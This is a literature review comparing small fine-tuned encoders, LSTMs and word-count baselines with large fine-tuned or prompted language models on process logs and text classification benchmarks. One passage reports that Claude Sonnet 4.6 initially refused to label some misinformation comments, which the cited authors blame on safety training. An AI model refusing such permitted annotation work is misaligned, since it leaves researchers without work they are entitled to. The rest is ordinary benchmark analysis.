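Weytjens and Weber were testing a more favourable result from *Domain Adaptation of LLMs for Process Data* (Oyamada, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuned language models could outperform recurrent networks (the family that includes LSTMs). A month after Weytjens and Weber's paper, *Revisiting Predictive Process Monitoring in the Age of Foundation Models* (Fertig, Kirchdorfer and Sesterhenn, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same five logs, with the same split into training and test cases. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

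| | LSTM, Oyamada | GPT-2, Oyamada | Qwen2.5 (0.5B), Oyamada | Llama 3.2 (1B), Oyamada | LSTM, Fertig | Llama 3.2 (1B), Fertig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPI12 | 83.6 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 74.5 | 78 ± 1 | 48 ± 11 |
| BPI17 | 88.6 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 86.9 | 85 ± 0 | 80 ± 4 |
| Prepaid travel | 80.5 | 77.2 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 78 ± 2 | 68 ± 18 |
| Travel permits | 76.0 | 74.5 | 78.9 | 76.2 | 73 ± 0 | 70 ± 4 |
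| Payment requests | 81.2 | 84.3 | 83.6 | 82.5 | 88 ± 2 | 88 ± 2 |

Even the earlier study gave only weak evidence for large models. LSTMs with roughly 100,000 to 200,000 parameters averaged 82.0%, compared with 83.1% for Qwen2.5, 81.1% for Llama and 80.6% for GPT-2. The language models had a clearer advantage over LSTMs that also had to predict how long the case would take, and this advantage was clearer in predicting the time than in predicting the next step.

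In the later study, the same Llama scored 17 points lower on prepaid travel and 27 points lower on BPI12. This is probably partly because Oyamada and colleagues report the best score from a search over settings, whereas Fertig and colleagues average over five seeds. With a standard deviation of 18 points, one lucky run on prepaid travel could easily reach 85%. On BPI12, 23% of the Llama's errors came from predicting the end of a case too early, a mistake the LSTM never made. Fertig and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters, which did not beat the LSTM on any of the five logs.

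The effect of age was also inconsistent. Qwen2.5 beat GPT-2 by 8.0 points on prepaid travel and 4.4 on travel permits, but in Weytjens and Weber's experiment, the even newer Qwen-3 trailed GPT-2 on both logs. The fine-tuning setup evidently mattered at least as much as the release date.

### Where the counting rule fails

The networks clearly outperformed the rule only on the two loan logs. Their advantage there was larger in macro-F1 than in accuracy, so they were probably better at predicting rare steps.

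But a slightly longer memory may be enough to close most of the gap. The counting model of Bollig and colleagues, which uses only the last four steps, scored 84.8% on BPI12 and 87.0% on BPI17. Their LSTM, which could use the whole history, scored 85.9% and 88.4%. They prepared the logs differently, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the others. On BPI18, a log of applications for farm subsidies, the counting model scored only 71.9% and the LSTM 82.1%. Some processes require a long memory, which an LSTM can provide without any pretraining.

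Every method did badly on BPI15, although its entropy of 0.25 bits suggests that it should be the easiest log. That figure is misleading because at least two thirds of the partial cases in the log occur only once. Each of these has only one recorded next event, so it adds nothing to the calculated entropy. A new building permit will usually have a history that is not in the log. Entropy calculated from a log reliably indicates how well a method could do only when most partial cases recur.

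On BPI19, the networks had high accuracy but very low macro-F1, because they predicted the common steps and ignored the rare ones.

The three BPI20 logs have the opposite problem to BPI15. The log of payment requests contains 30,153 partial cases but only 245 different ones, and the ten most common make up 78% of the total. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that, under the usual ways of dividing a log, most test histories also occur in the training data. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) had already concluded that a naive baseline could solve the task on the commonly used logs. A better model has little room to score higher on these benchmarks, so they are weak evidence that size and pretraining wouldn't help with a more complicated process.

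### Codes in place of words

The models also lost much of what they had learned in pretraining and could carry over only their general ability to process sequences. Weytjens and Weber replaced the input layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output layer, which turns vectors into predictions. Each type of step became a numbered code with a new vector that the model had to learn from the log. GPT-2 may have learned from its training text that approval tends to follow submission, but it could not connect this with the codes for those steps.

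Weytjens and Weber also froze all the transformer blocks except the first and last, apart from some small scaling parameters. In preliminary tests, this worked at least as well as the alternatives they tried, including full fine-tuning, so it was probably not a handicap, even though the models trained from scratch could adjust every layer. The learning rate of 0.005, used for all but the largest GPT-2, is high for a pretrained model and could have damaged what the unfrozen blocks had learned. But they chose it after pilot runs, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result.

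A control with frozen random blocks would have shown whether the pretrained blocks contributed anything. If GPT-2 had done equally well with random weights in its frozen blocks, the new input and output layers and the two unfrozen blocks would have accounted for all of its performance.

Padella, de Leoni and Dumas (2026), in *Exploring LLM Features in Predictive Process Monitoring for Small-Scale Event-Logs*, directly measured how much the words in a log matter. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 completed cases in a prompt and asked whether a particular step would occur in an unfinished case. They then repeated the test with meaningless four-character codes in place of step and attribute names. They also trained CatBoost, a method based on decision trees, on 100 cases.

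| F1 | Gemini, real names | Gemini, codes | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans (BPI12) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Closing bank accounts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Hospital emergency department | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Removing the names lowered all three scores by statistically significant amounts. But Gemini still did well with the codes, so most of its success at this task came from patterns in the examples. The names mattered much more for predicting how long a case would take. Removing them raised the average error in the hospital log from 115 minutes to 2,077.

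Keeping the words does not guarantee success either. In *Evaluating the Ability of LLMs to Solve Semantics-Aware Process Mining Tasks*, Rebmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) turned cases into text and found that a fine-tuned Llama learned such tasks better than RoBERTa, though each pass through the data took up to 25 times as long. Oyamada and colleagues object that the prompts for next activity prediction listed only the steps possible in that version of the process, which gave away part of the answer. When they listed all the steps in the training data instead, a fine-tuned Llama scored between 11% and 42% on the five logs.

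Those low scores don't show that the words were useless, because something probably went wrong in the training or in reading off the answers. On BPI12 the Llama scored 11%, while Fertig and colleagues got 23% by always predicting the most common step. A model that has learned anything from the training cases should at least match that. One known problem was that the step names in BPI12 mixed Dutch and English, and the score was only 2% before the researchers translated them all into English.

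Pretraining is therefore most likely to be wasted when the inputs are arbitrary codes and the training data already cover most of the cases that will come up. The first condition doesn't apply to a developer who sorts complaints, because they keep the model's own tokenizer and input layer, so the model can still use what it has learned about the words. A simple baseline can show whether the second condition holds before anyone pays for a large model. For text, a classifier based on word counts is the equivalent of the counting rule.

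The number of labelled examples may also matter. Gemini had 100 cases, while the smallest of Weytjens and Weber's logs had 1,791. ConfliBERT's advantage over BERT was likewise largest when there were few labels. Weytjens and Weber did not train on smaller samples of their logs, so pretraining might still help a company that has recorded only a few dozen cases.

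## Fine-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against RoBERTa on 22 datasets

Fine-tuned models with several billion parameters usually beat small encoders on ordinary text, although size helped little on process logs, where the models had to work with codes. The broadest evidence for this advantage comes from *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025). Across its 22 datasets, Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, scored about 3.3 points higher on average than RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019.

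The study compared twelve classifiers, ranging from methods that only count words, through BERT and RoBERTa, to Llama, Mistral, BloomZ and DeepSeek models. Each had to identify either the topic of a text or its sentiment. The study used cross-validation, which divides a dataset into equal parts, trains on all but one and tests on the remaining part, then repeats this until every part has been the test set, so that one lucky choice of test texts can't decide the result.

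### Low-rank fine-tuning of a quantized model

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter and has to keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. For 8 billion parameters, this takes well over 100 gigabytes, more than most graphics processors have.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. Most of a transformer's parameters sit in matrices, tables of numbers that multiply the token vectors. If W is such a matrix, with d rows and k columns, the adapted model uses

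W + (α/r) · B · A,

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scale. Training changes only A and B. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million parameters, but with r = 16 its correction has only about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

Quantization reduces the memory needed for the parameters that fine-tuning leaves unchanged. It rounds each one from 16 bits to 4, so 8 billion parameters take up about 4 gigabytes instead of 16. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) combines the two techniques, both for decoders with a classification layer and for decoders that generate the category name.

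Training so few parameters sometimes doesn't lower scores. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) lists a GLUE average of 88.5 for DeBERTaV3-base when LoRA trained 1.33 million parameters, and 88.3 when full fine-tuning trained all 184 million. But in *UltraBERT-JEV* (2026), a Qwen3 decoder with 0.6 billion parameters scored 63.0% on the main test set with LoRA and 67.6% with full fine-tuning. Cunha and colleagues' large models might therefore have scored somewhat higher with full fine-tuning.

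### Large gains, ties and word counts

One of the large gains was on DBLP, a collection of computer science publications sorted by research area. RoBERTa scored 81.4 and Llama 3.1 scored 87.8, which closes about a third of the gap between RoBERTa's score and 100.

The two were practically tied on three other datasets: TREC, Reuters and a set of Twitter posts. TREC consists of short questions sorted by the kind of answer they need. Small models already get nearly all of it right, so there is little room for improvement. Reuters is a collection of news stories, and many of its categories have only a handful of examples, so macro-F1 is noisy there and can hide a moderate difference between models.

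On 20 Newsgroups, even a linear classifier nearly matched the large models. This kind of classifier ignores word order and computes a score for each category,

score(category) = b + Σ w(word, category) · x(word),

where x(word) is the number of times the word occurs in the text, multiplied by log(N/n). Here N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 texts, "the" occurs in nearly all of them and gets a multiplier close to 0, while a word that occurs in 50 gets 5.3. The weights w and the constant b, which each category has, come from training.

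The 20 categories are internet discussion groups on subjects such as hockey, motorcycles and cryptography. A post that mentions a goalie almost certainly comes from the hockey group, and a linear classifier can learn this from a few examples. A network that also processes the rest of the sentence therefore gains little accuracy.

Averaged over all 22 datasets, the large models beat the word-count methods by 7.1%, and the largest gain was 26%. Word-count methods are therefore nearly as good on some tasks but far behind on others.

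### An average gain of 1.9% or 3.3 points

The abstract reports that large models beat small ones by 1.9% on average, but in the results table Llama 3.1 leads RoBERTa by an average of about 3.3 points. The difference in units doesn't explain the gap, since 1.9% of a score of 80 is only 1.5 points.

The abstract also gives 4.9% as the largest gain over small models, but Llama's lead on DBLP is 7.9% of RoBERTa's score. The abstract's figures must either contain a mistake or describe another comparison, perhaps with the best small model on each dataset. The relevant figure for someone choosing between RoBERTa and Llama 3.1 is 3.3 points.

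### Training and running costs

The large models were on average 8.5 times slower than the small ones and 590 times slower than the word-count methods. A job that takes a small model 20 minutes would take a large one nearly three hours. The extra time becomes an obstacle for someone who retrains dozens of classifiers every week, though hardly for a developer who trains one a year.

The compute needed to run the classifier usually matters more over time. A transformer needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs more than 20 times as many as RoBERTa-large and more than 60 times as many as RoBERTa-base. LoRA doesn't reduce this, because every text still has to pass through the whole model.

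### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

Cunha and colleagues searched for good settings more thoroughly for some models than for others, which could explain part of any gap. They also left out the strongest small encoders, DeBERTaV3 and ModernBERT. DeBERTaV3 scores about two points higher than RoBERTa on GLUE. If that advantage carried over to these datasets, it would equal more than half of Llama's average lead over RoBERTa.

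The 22 datasets are not independent tests. Two of the sentiment sets, pang_movie and Movie Review, contain exactly 10,662 texts each and are probably the same collection under two names. Others draw on the same body of film reviews. Performance on these reviews therefore counts several times in a model's average.

The large models' pretraining data may also have included some of the test texts, since the datasets are public, mostly old, and easy to find on the web. RoBERTa was pretrained on web pages too, but on far fewer. However, the large models gained little on 20 Newsgroups and Reuters, which have been in circulation since the 1990s. If exposure to test texts raised scores by several points, the gains on these two datasets should have been larger.

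### A comparison that includes DeBERTaV3

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, used a stronger small-model baseline. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large and DeBERTaV3-large on 500 labelled examples of each task, and trained two simpler classifiers on the same examples. For each task, they kept the small model that did best on a separate set of texts. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B, an open decoder more than 60 times larger than either RoBERTa-large or DeBERTaV3-large, on the same 500 examples. The tasks use different measures, but the best possible score is always 100.

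| Task | Best small model | Qwen3.8-27B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in news (TB-Dense) | 30.8 | 68.9 | 38.1 |
| Stance of a social media post | 69.8 | 79.5 | 9.7 |
| Order of events in news (MATRES) | 73.8 | 81.3 | 7.5 |
| Kind of implicit hate speech | 56.2 | 63.5 | 7.3 |
| Purpose of an edit to a research paper | 75.1 | 81.7 | 6.6 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 64.4 | 70.0 | 5.6 |
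| Hate speech (Latent Hate) | 61.4 | 66.6 | 5.2 |
| Harmful life advice | 94.4 | 96.4 | 2.0 |
| Subject of a research paper | 55.1 | 56.9 | 1.8 |
| Essay organisation | 65.9 | 66.3 | 0.4 |
| Stated and implied meaning | 85.9 | 85.9 | −0.1 |
| Essay content | 69.7 | 68.6 | −1.1 |
| Essay language | 64.0 | 57.4 | −6.7 |

The first nine gains are statistically significant, and none of the losses are. The encoder's score on the task with the 38-point gain ranged from 23.1 to 41.5 depending on the random seed, so that gain reflects failed training more than model size. Excluding that task, the average gain is 3.2 points, almost the same as Llama's lead over RoBERTa. Large models evidently keep their advantage when compared with DeBERTaV3, although the one tested here is more than three times the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

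Šuppa and Kopčan tuned the small models only lightly, and 500 examples are few for an encoder. The large model had one run per task and often did best in its last pass through the data, so it might have gained from longer training. The tasks are also harder than the average classification job. On all of them, a prompted model had scored below an earlier published method, often because the annotators had followed rules that the category names don't convey.

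The essay results may have a technical cause. The evaluation measure penalizes near misses less than large errors, but the large model was trained to treat each score as a separate category. During training, giving a 4 to an essay that deserved a 5 therefore counted as no better than giving it a 1.

More labels can help as much as a larger model. On seven of the 13 tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model scored more than half a point below the original paper's method, which was trained on the full training set. For example, on the task about stated and implied meaning, the original method scored 92.4 and the large model 85.9. A developer who can afford either a bigger graphics processor or several thousand more labels therefore can't assume the processor will help more.

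The large model took 1.03 hours to train on an H100, a data-centre processor. The small models took 0.37 hours on a cheaper consumer graphics card, so the difference in cost is larger than the difference in training time.

### How much larger the decoder has to be

In matched pairs of models with up to a billion parameters, the encoder beat the decoder on MNLI, so a decoder needs extra size just to catch up. *UltraBERT-JEV* gives a rough idea of how much. On its main test set, encoders with 380 million parameters scored between 69.7% and 72.1%, depending on the training recipe. A fully fine-tuned Qwen3 decoder with 0.6 billion parameters scored 67.6%, and one with 4 billion, trained with LoRA, scored 77.3%.

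The larger decoder was ahead by at least five points, but it had about ten times as many parameters as the encoders. The datasets include multi-step questions and tests of physical common sense, where size probably helps more than it would in sorting letters by department.

### Financial text

Two studies of financial text reach different conclusions about size, largely because they chose different small models.

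*Financial Text Classification Based On rLoRA Finetuning On Qwen3-8B model* (2025) used only BERT and RoBERTa as its small pretrained models.

| Accuracy | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| RoBERTa | 79.3% | 86.1% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 81.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama-7B | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama2-7B | 83.2% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 93.2% |

All four decoders beat both encoders. On topics, Qwen3-8B leads Llama 2 by 4.4 points, while Llama 2 leads RoBERTa by less than three. Llama 2 and Qwen3-8B are nearly the same size, so most of the gain on topics comes from changes between 2023 and 2025 or from the fine-tuning, not from the number of parameters. The paper's purpose was to promote Qwen3-8B, so that model may have received the most careful tuning. On sentiment, most of the gain is instead between RoBERTa and the older decoders.

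Kumar, Vidyaratne and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of encoders in *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*. Their models classified short, self-contradictory passages by which of 11 kinds of contradiction they contained. For example, one passage requires safety certification for all frontline staff and later makes it voluntary for some of them.

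| | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base | 184 million | 49.6% |
| FinBERT | 110 million | 59.3% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 300 million | 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, quantized, with LoRA | 9 billion | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, quantized, with LoRA | 27 billion | 62.9% |

Kumar and colleagues found that the large models beat DeBERTaV3 by 12 or 13 points but had a much smaller lead over two other encoders. EmbeddingGemma, which Google released in 2025 for search and similar uses, scored one point below the 27-billion-parameter model, a difference about the size of the standard error on 1,782 test passages. FinBERT, a BERT from 2019 with further pretraining on financial text, also came close.

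DeBERTaV3's low score is somewhat suspect. It comes from a single run, and the model's macro-F1 was six points below its accuracy, so it seems to have done very badly on some categories. Language models, including some Qwen3.5 models, wrote all the passages. That may have made the text easier for the fine-tuned Qwen models, but they still didn't clearly beat the small encoder.

### Discourse relations in 38 collections of text

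Decoders show a larger advantage in discourse relation classification, where the model decides how two pieces of text are connected. In "The match was off. The pitch had flooded", for example, the second sentence gives the cause of the first. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DeDisCo at the DISRPT 2025 Shared Task*, trained models to choose among 17 such relations in 38 collections of text in 16 languages.

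Their decoder was Qwen3-4B, with one layer removed to meet the competition's size limit. They fine-tuned all its remaining parameters. Their encoder was half of mT5-XL, an older multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters in total. Both are large compared with RoBERTa, so this compares a new decoder with an old encoder more than it compares a large model with a small one.

The decoder was more accurate on 34 of the 38 collections and led by 6.9 points on average. However, only the decoder received the sentences before and after the two pieces of text. Ju and colleagues also tested the decoder without those sentences.

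| Accuracy | Encoder | Decoder | Decoder without the surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 38 collections | 64.3% | 71.3% | 66.6% |
| Polish | 55.1% | 74.0% | 54.0% |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 41.4% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| German (one of two collections) | 49.8% | 67.0% | 51.3% |
| Dutch | 53.9% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| English papers on COVID-19 | 73.1% | 68.2% | 71.0% |

When the decoder gets the same text as the encoder, its average lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 2.2, and its 19-point lead on Polish, the largest of all, disappears. The decoder's ability to use extra text is still a real advantage, since extra text often made the encoder worse. But a developer whose texts have no surrounding context, such as single product reviews, should expect a lead closer to 2.2 points.

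Three of the decoder's four losses are by about a point or less. The fourth, a 4.8-point loss on papers about COVID-19, probably has little to do with the model. The decoder also received details such as the distance between the two pieces of text, and without them it scored 73.2%, level with the encoder. The competition provided no training examples from the COVID-19 papers, so the decoder may have learned to use the details in ways that did not suit those papers.

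### Emotion

The two relevant studies of emotion classification are less favourable to large models, but one of them did not fine-tune the large model. In *Do LLMs Outperform Fine-tuned Transformers in Emotion Classification?*, Meinert and Koufakou (2026) prompted a Llama model on several emotion datasets and compared it with published results for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Without examples in the prompt, Llama consistently did worse than RoBERTa. Adding a few examples helped a great deal on some datasets but not all. The study does not show whether a fine-tuned Llama would have outperformed RoBERTa.

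Biswas, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models using 10,000 Arabic tweets, each of which could express several emotions. Pretrained encoders outperformed both prompted models and fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Phi. Two of the encoders, AraBERT and CaMeLBERT, were trained mainly on Arabic, whereas Llama's training text is mostly English. A small model's training on the relevant language can evidently matter more than a large model's size, as training on the relevant subject did when ConfliBERT beat a fine-tuned Llama on reports of terrorist attacks.

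### Which datasets gain from size

Larger models seem to help least when single words reveal the category, as in 20 Newsgroups. Most of the larger gains in Šuppa and Kopčan's experiment came from tasks where single words don't reveal it. For example, posts for and against lockdowns both use the word "lockdown", and two reports can name the same events in a different order. If a linear classifier comes close to RoBERTa, a much larger model is unlikely to improve the result by much.

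One exception to this rule is recognising what a text implies. This task also depends on more than single words, but the 27-billion-parameter model only tied with a small encoder on it.

Background knowledge may be another reason for the gains. Classifying a paper on branch prediction as computer architecture requires knowing that the phrase refers to processors. Large models were trained on far more text about such subjects, which would fit the result on DBLP and the gains on hate speech that relies on coded expressions. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, for example by comparing results on papers about familiar and obscure topics.

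Larger models do not seem to help most when labels are scarce. Ju and colleagues suggest that they do for discourse relations, but in their own results the decoder led by only 1.4 points on the very small Czech collection and by 6.5 on the largest English one, which has about 80 times as much text. *VRLLM* (2026) also reports that encoders did substantially worse than decoders even after fine-tuning on a million examples, though its inputs were rows of tables written out as text, which are quite unlike letters or reviews.

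Size may help more when the categories change after training. Maheshwari and Raina (2026), in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification*, trained two systems on four news collections and supplied the list of categories with each text. One was Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, trained with LoRA, and the other was a 680-million-parameter system built on RoBERTa. Llama led by an average of 4.5 points on new texts from the same collections. It led by 6.9 points on four collections that neither system had trained on, though most of the difference comes from one collection.

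The smaller system also had a disadvantage compared with an ordinary RoBERTa classifier. A separate, frozen model compressed each text into one vector, and RoBERTa received only this vector and the category names. This made training very fast (one pass through the data took Llama about 170 times as long), but it probably lost details that would have helped to tell similar categories apart.

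## Prompting a large model against training a small one

A developer with no labelled examples can describe the categories in words and let a pretrained model choose among them, which is called zero-shot prompting. In 2024, Bucher and Martini found that small fine-tuned models beat zero-shot prompting of GPT-4 and Claude on every task they tried, according to *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026). Results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed.

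### Four ways to label a text without examples

Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, compared 38 models on 22 English datasets without giving them labelled examples from those datasets. The models classified text by sentiment, topic, emotion or intent (what a user wants from, say, a bank or a voice assistant), all using the same short descriptions of the categories.

The benchmark covers four families of model that could match a message to a description of its category. For example, a bank might need to match the message "My new card still isn't here" to the description "The customer is asking about card delivery".

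An entailment model is an encoder fine-tuned on MNLI and similar data. It takes the message as the first sentence and a category's description as the second, and estimates whether the first entails the second. It does this for every category, and the message is assigned to the one with the highest entailment score.

An embedding model turns the message into one vector, u, and each description into another, v. The winner is the category with the highest cosine similarity,

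u · v / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The message and the description never meet inside the network.

Search engines use rerankers to sort documents by relevance to a query. Here the message is the query and the descriptions are the documents. The reranker processes the message and a description together, so the tokens of each can use information from the other. The classifier then chooses the most relevant description.

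A prompted language model receives the message and all the descriptions as a multiple-choice question. The program picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability.

These methods need different amounts of computation when there are many categories. Banking77, one of the datasets, has 77 categories, so an entailment model or a reranker has to process each message 77 times, once for each category, while an embedding model processes it only once because the developer can store the vectors of the category descriptions. Aarab found that embedding models offered the best balance of accuracy and speed.

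### How much each family gains from size

Qwen3-Reranker-8B scored highest, with an average macro-F1 of 0.72. The best language model scored 0.67, the best embedding model 0.62 and the best entailment model 0.60. Encoders without this extra training scored 0.30 or less.

Aarab concludes that rerankers improve steadily with size, embedding and entailment models level off, and language models improve sharply between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Comparing pairs of models from the same maker is a better test of the effect of size.

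| | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (DeBERTaV3) | 0.55 (184M) | 0.59 (434M) | 3.2 points |
| Reranker (Qwen3) | 0.61 (0.6B) | 0.72 (8B) | 2.9 points |
| Embedding (Qwen3) | 0.58 (0.6B) | 0.59 (8B) | 0.3 points |
| Language model (Gemma 3) | 0.28 (270M) | 0.36 (1B) | 4.2 points |
| Language model (Qwen3) | 0.65 (4B) | 0.66 (8B) | 1.0 point |

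The pairs support the conclusions about rerankers and embedding models. Another reranker, BGE, also gained six points from base to large. Of three other embedding models, one gained four points, one stayed the same and one lost two points.

The evidence that entailment models stop improving with size is weak. Aarab tested them only in base and large sizes, and the large ones scored 3.5 points higher on average. For each doubling in size, DeBERTaV3 gained about as much as the Qwen3 reranker. The comparison included no entailment model with several billion parameters, so larger ones might score higher still. A newer encoder did not help. With the same entailment training, the large DeBERTaV3 from 2021 scored 0.59 and the large ModernBERT from 2024 scored 0.55.

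The sharp rise in scores among language models mostly reflects differences between makers. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and Microsoft's similar-sized Phi-4-mini both scored 0.43, whereas Qwen3-4B scored 0.65. Larger models did only slightly better, with Qwen3-8B at 0.66 and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo at 0.67. Good zero-shot classification may require about 3 billion parameters, but having that many clearly doesn't guarantee it.

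The averages also depend on the choice of datasets. Half of the 22 are topic datasets, including four on different kinds of abuse in Wikipedia comments, and language models did best on topics. If sentiment, topic, intent and emotion count equally, Mistral-Nemo drops from 0.67 to 0.59 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B rises from 0.59 to 0.61. The 8B reranker still leads, with 0.69. This weighting has its own weakness, since a quarter of the average then comes from just two emotion datasets. On intent alone, Mistral-Nemo scored 0.46 and the 8B reranker 0.70. These results suggest that a developer with dozens of customer intents should try a reranker or an embedding model before a language model.

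### Patterns, meaning and knowledge

The benchmark doesn't show how well a model trained on the task would have done. *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned encoders of 100 to 125 million parameters with decoders of 7 to 8 billion on six datasets. It tests the decoders in two ways, by prompting them without examples and by training a small classifier on the vectors inside the frozen decoder. The second method uses the same labels as fine-tuning an encoder.

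| Accuracy | Best fine-tuned encoder | Classifier on the decoder's vectors | Prompted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese hate speech | 89.6% | 83.2% | 72.8% |
| The same, with words replaced by emoji | 85.4% | 79.0% | 69.1% |
| The same, with words replaced by homophones | 84.5% | 75.5% | 68.6% |
| Legal text in source code | 96.0% | 92.3% | 80.3% |
| Malicious code | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.1% |
| True and false statements | 75.7% | 89.3% | 85.7% |

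Zhang and colleagues advise developers to use small encoders for tasks where the wording follows recognisable patterns, and large models for tasks that need either a deep understanding of the text or knowledge that the training examples can't supply.

Their results support the advice about patterns. People who disguise hate speech tend to replace the same words in the same ways, and an encoder can learn these patterns from examples. On the three hate speech datasets, the best encoders had F1 scores of 85 to 89. GPT-4o scored 74 to 80, which was better than the smaller decoder.

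The advice about knowledge is also plausible. "The Danube flows through Lisbon" is an ordinary sentence, and a model can only label it false if it knows where the Danube is. A few thousand labelled statements about other places won't help. The prompted decoder beat the best encoder by ten points without any labels. Šuppa and Kopčan found the same advantage on another test of factual statements, where a prompted model had an AUC of 96.9, compared with 86.6 for the published method.

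None of the six datasets separately tests deep understanding, so the recommendation for that kind of task has little support. Šuppa and Kopčan's task about stated and implied meaning comes close, but a prompted model scored 77.0 on it, well below the small encoder's 85.9. Understanding a text is evidently different from knowing how annotators have divided up its meanings.

### Categories that mean more than their names

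Šuppa and Kopčan tested prompting on a much larger scale, with 46 English test sets from 23 recent papers. They mainly used Jev, a "decision model" from the company TypeSafe, which takes a question with a fixed list of options and returns a probability for each. They counted Jev as a replacement for the paper's own method if it scored higher or at most half a point lower.

Jev could replace the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. These included all 8 sets where the published method had not learned from the task's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. These proportions wouldn't hold for an average set of tasks, because the researchers deliberately included many hard ones.

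They attribute 18 of the 34 failures to the annotators' unstated rules. In one collection of hate speech, for example, "Incitement to Violence" also covers posts that promote hate groups. Jev applied the label in its literal sense to 85 posts, while the annotators applied it to 150. Adding such rules to the prompt improved results by only 2.5 points on average.

The same problem affects a study of how Reddit users respond to misinformation. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 900 comments about three false or misleading claims and labelled each as believing the claim, correcting it or neither. They fine-tuned DistilBERT and RoBERTa on 240 comments per claim and prompted seven larger models, first with generic category names such as "spreads misinformation" and then with more specific ones for each claim.

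| Average macro-F1 | Generic names | Specific names |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large-MNLI (entailment) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.59 | |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.62 | |

The abstract compares RoBERTa's 0.62 with 0.50 for the best prompted model, but that 12-point lead applies only to the generic names. With specific names, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five points of RoBERTa and two of DistilBERT. This second comparison slightly favors Sonnet, because the researchers wrote the specific names after studying the labelled comments.

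Lee and colleagues attribute Sonnet's poor result with generic names to safety training that makes it reluctant to accuse anyone of spreading misinformation. Sonnet did refuse to answer at first, but only for 5 of the 900 comments. The vagueness of the names probably matters more. One of the claims is that Donald Trump told Americans to drink bleach, and the annotators counted ridicule and political jokes about it as belief. A model given only the phrase "spreads misinformation" is unlikely to guess that they did.

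Category names matter even more for entailment models. *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection* (Fahs, Berjawi and Khatoun, 2026) used four of them to classify news sentences by whether they entailed "This example is biased" or "This example is not biased". Three scored at or barely above chance. Entailment training concerns what a sentence claims, while bias often lies in the choice of words. Fine-tuning on about 2,700 sentences raised scores by 22 to 28 points. The researchers tried only this one wording and tested no prompted language models.

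### Where prompting does as well or better

Prompting works best when the category names mean what they appear to mean. In *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages*, Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2025) compared nine prompted language models with fine-tuned versions of XLM-RoBERTa. They ranked the ten systems from 1 (best) to 10 on each of 14 test sets, which were in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian.

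| Average rank | South Slavic sets | English sets | All 14 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.55 | 1.33 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4o | 2.45 | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 2.82 | 4.67 | 3.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.55 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.36 |

Most of the prompted models matched or beat a small model fine-tuned on 13,000 labelled sentences at classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, where the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral" need little explanation. The fine-tuned models did better than most prompted ones at classifying topics and genres of web text, where the annotators had followed detailed guidelines.

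Average ranks don't show how large the performance gaps are, and some of the test sets are small. The three South Slavic genre sets, where fine-tuning had its clearest advantage, have 80 texts each, and the researchers had removed the more difficult texts. Large models may also have contributed to the small topic classifiers' ability, since these classifiers come from projects in which researchers used large language models to annotate existing texts.

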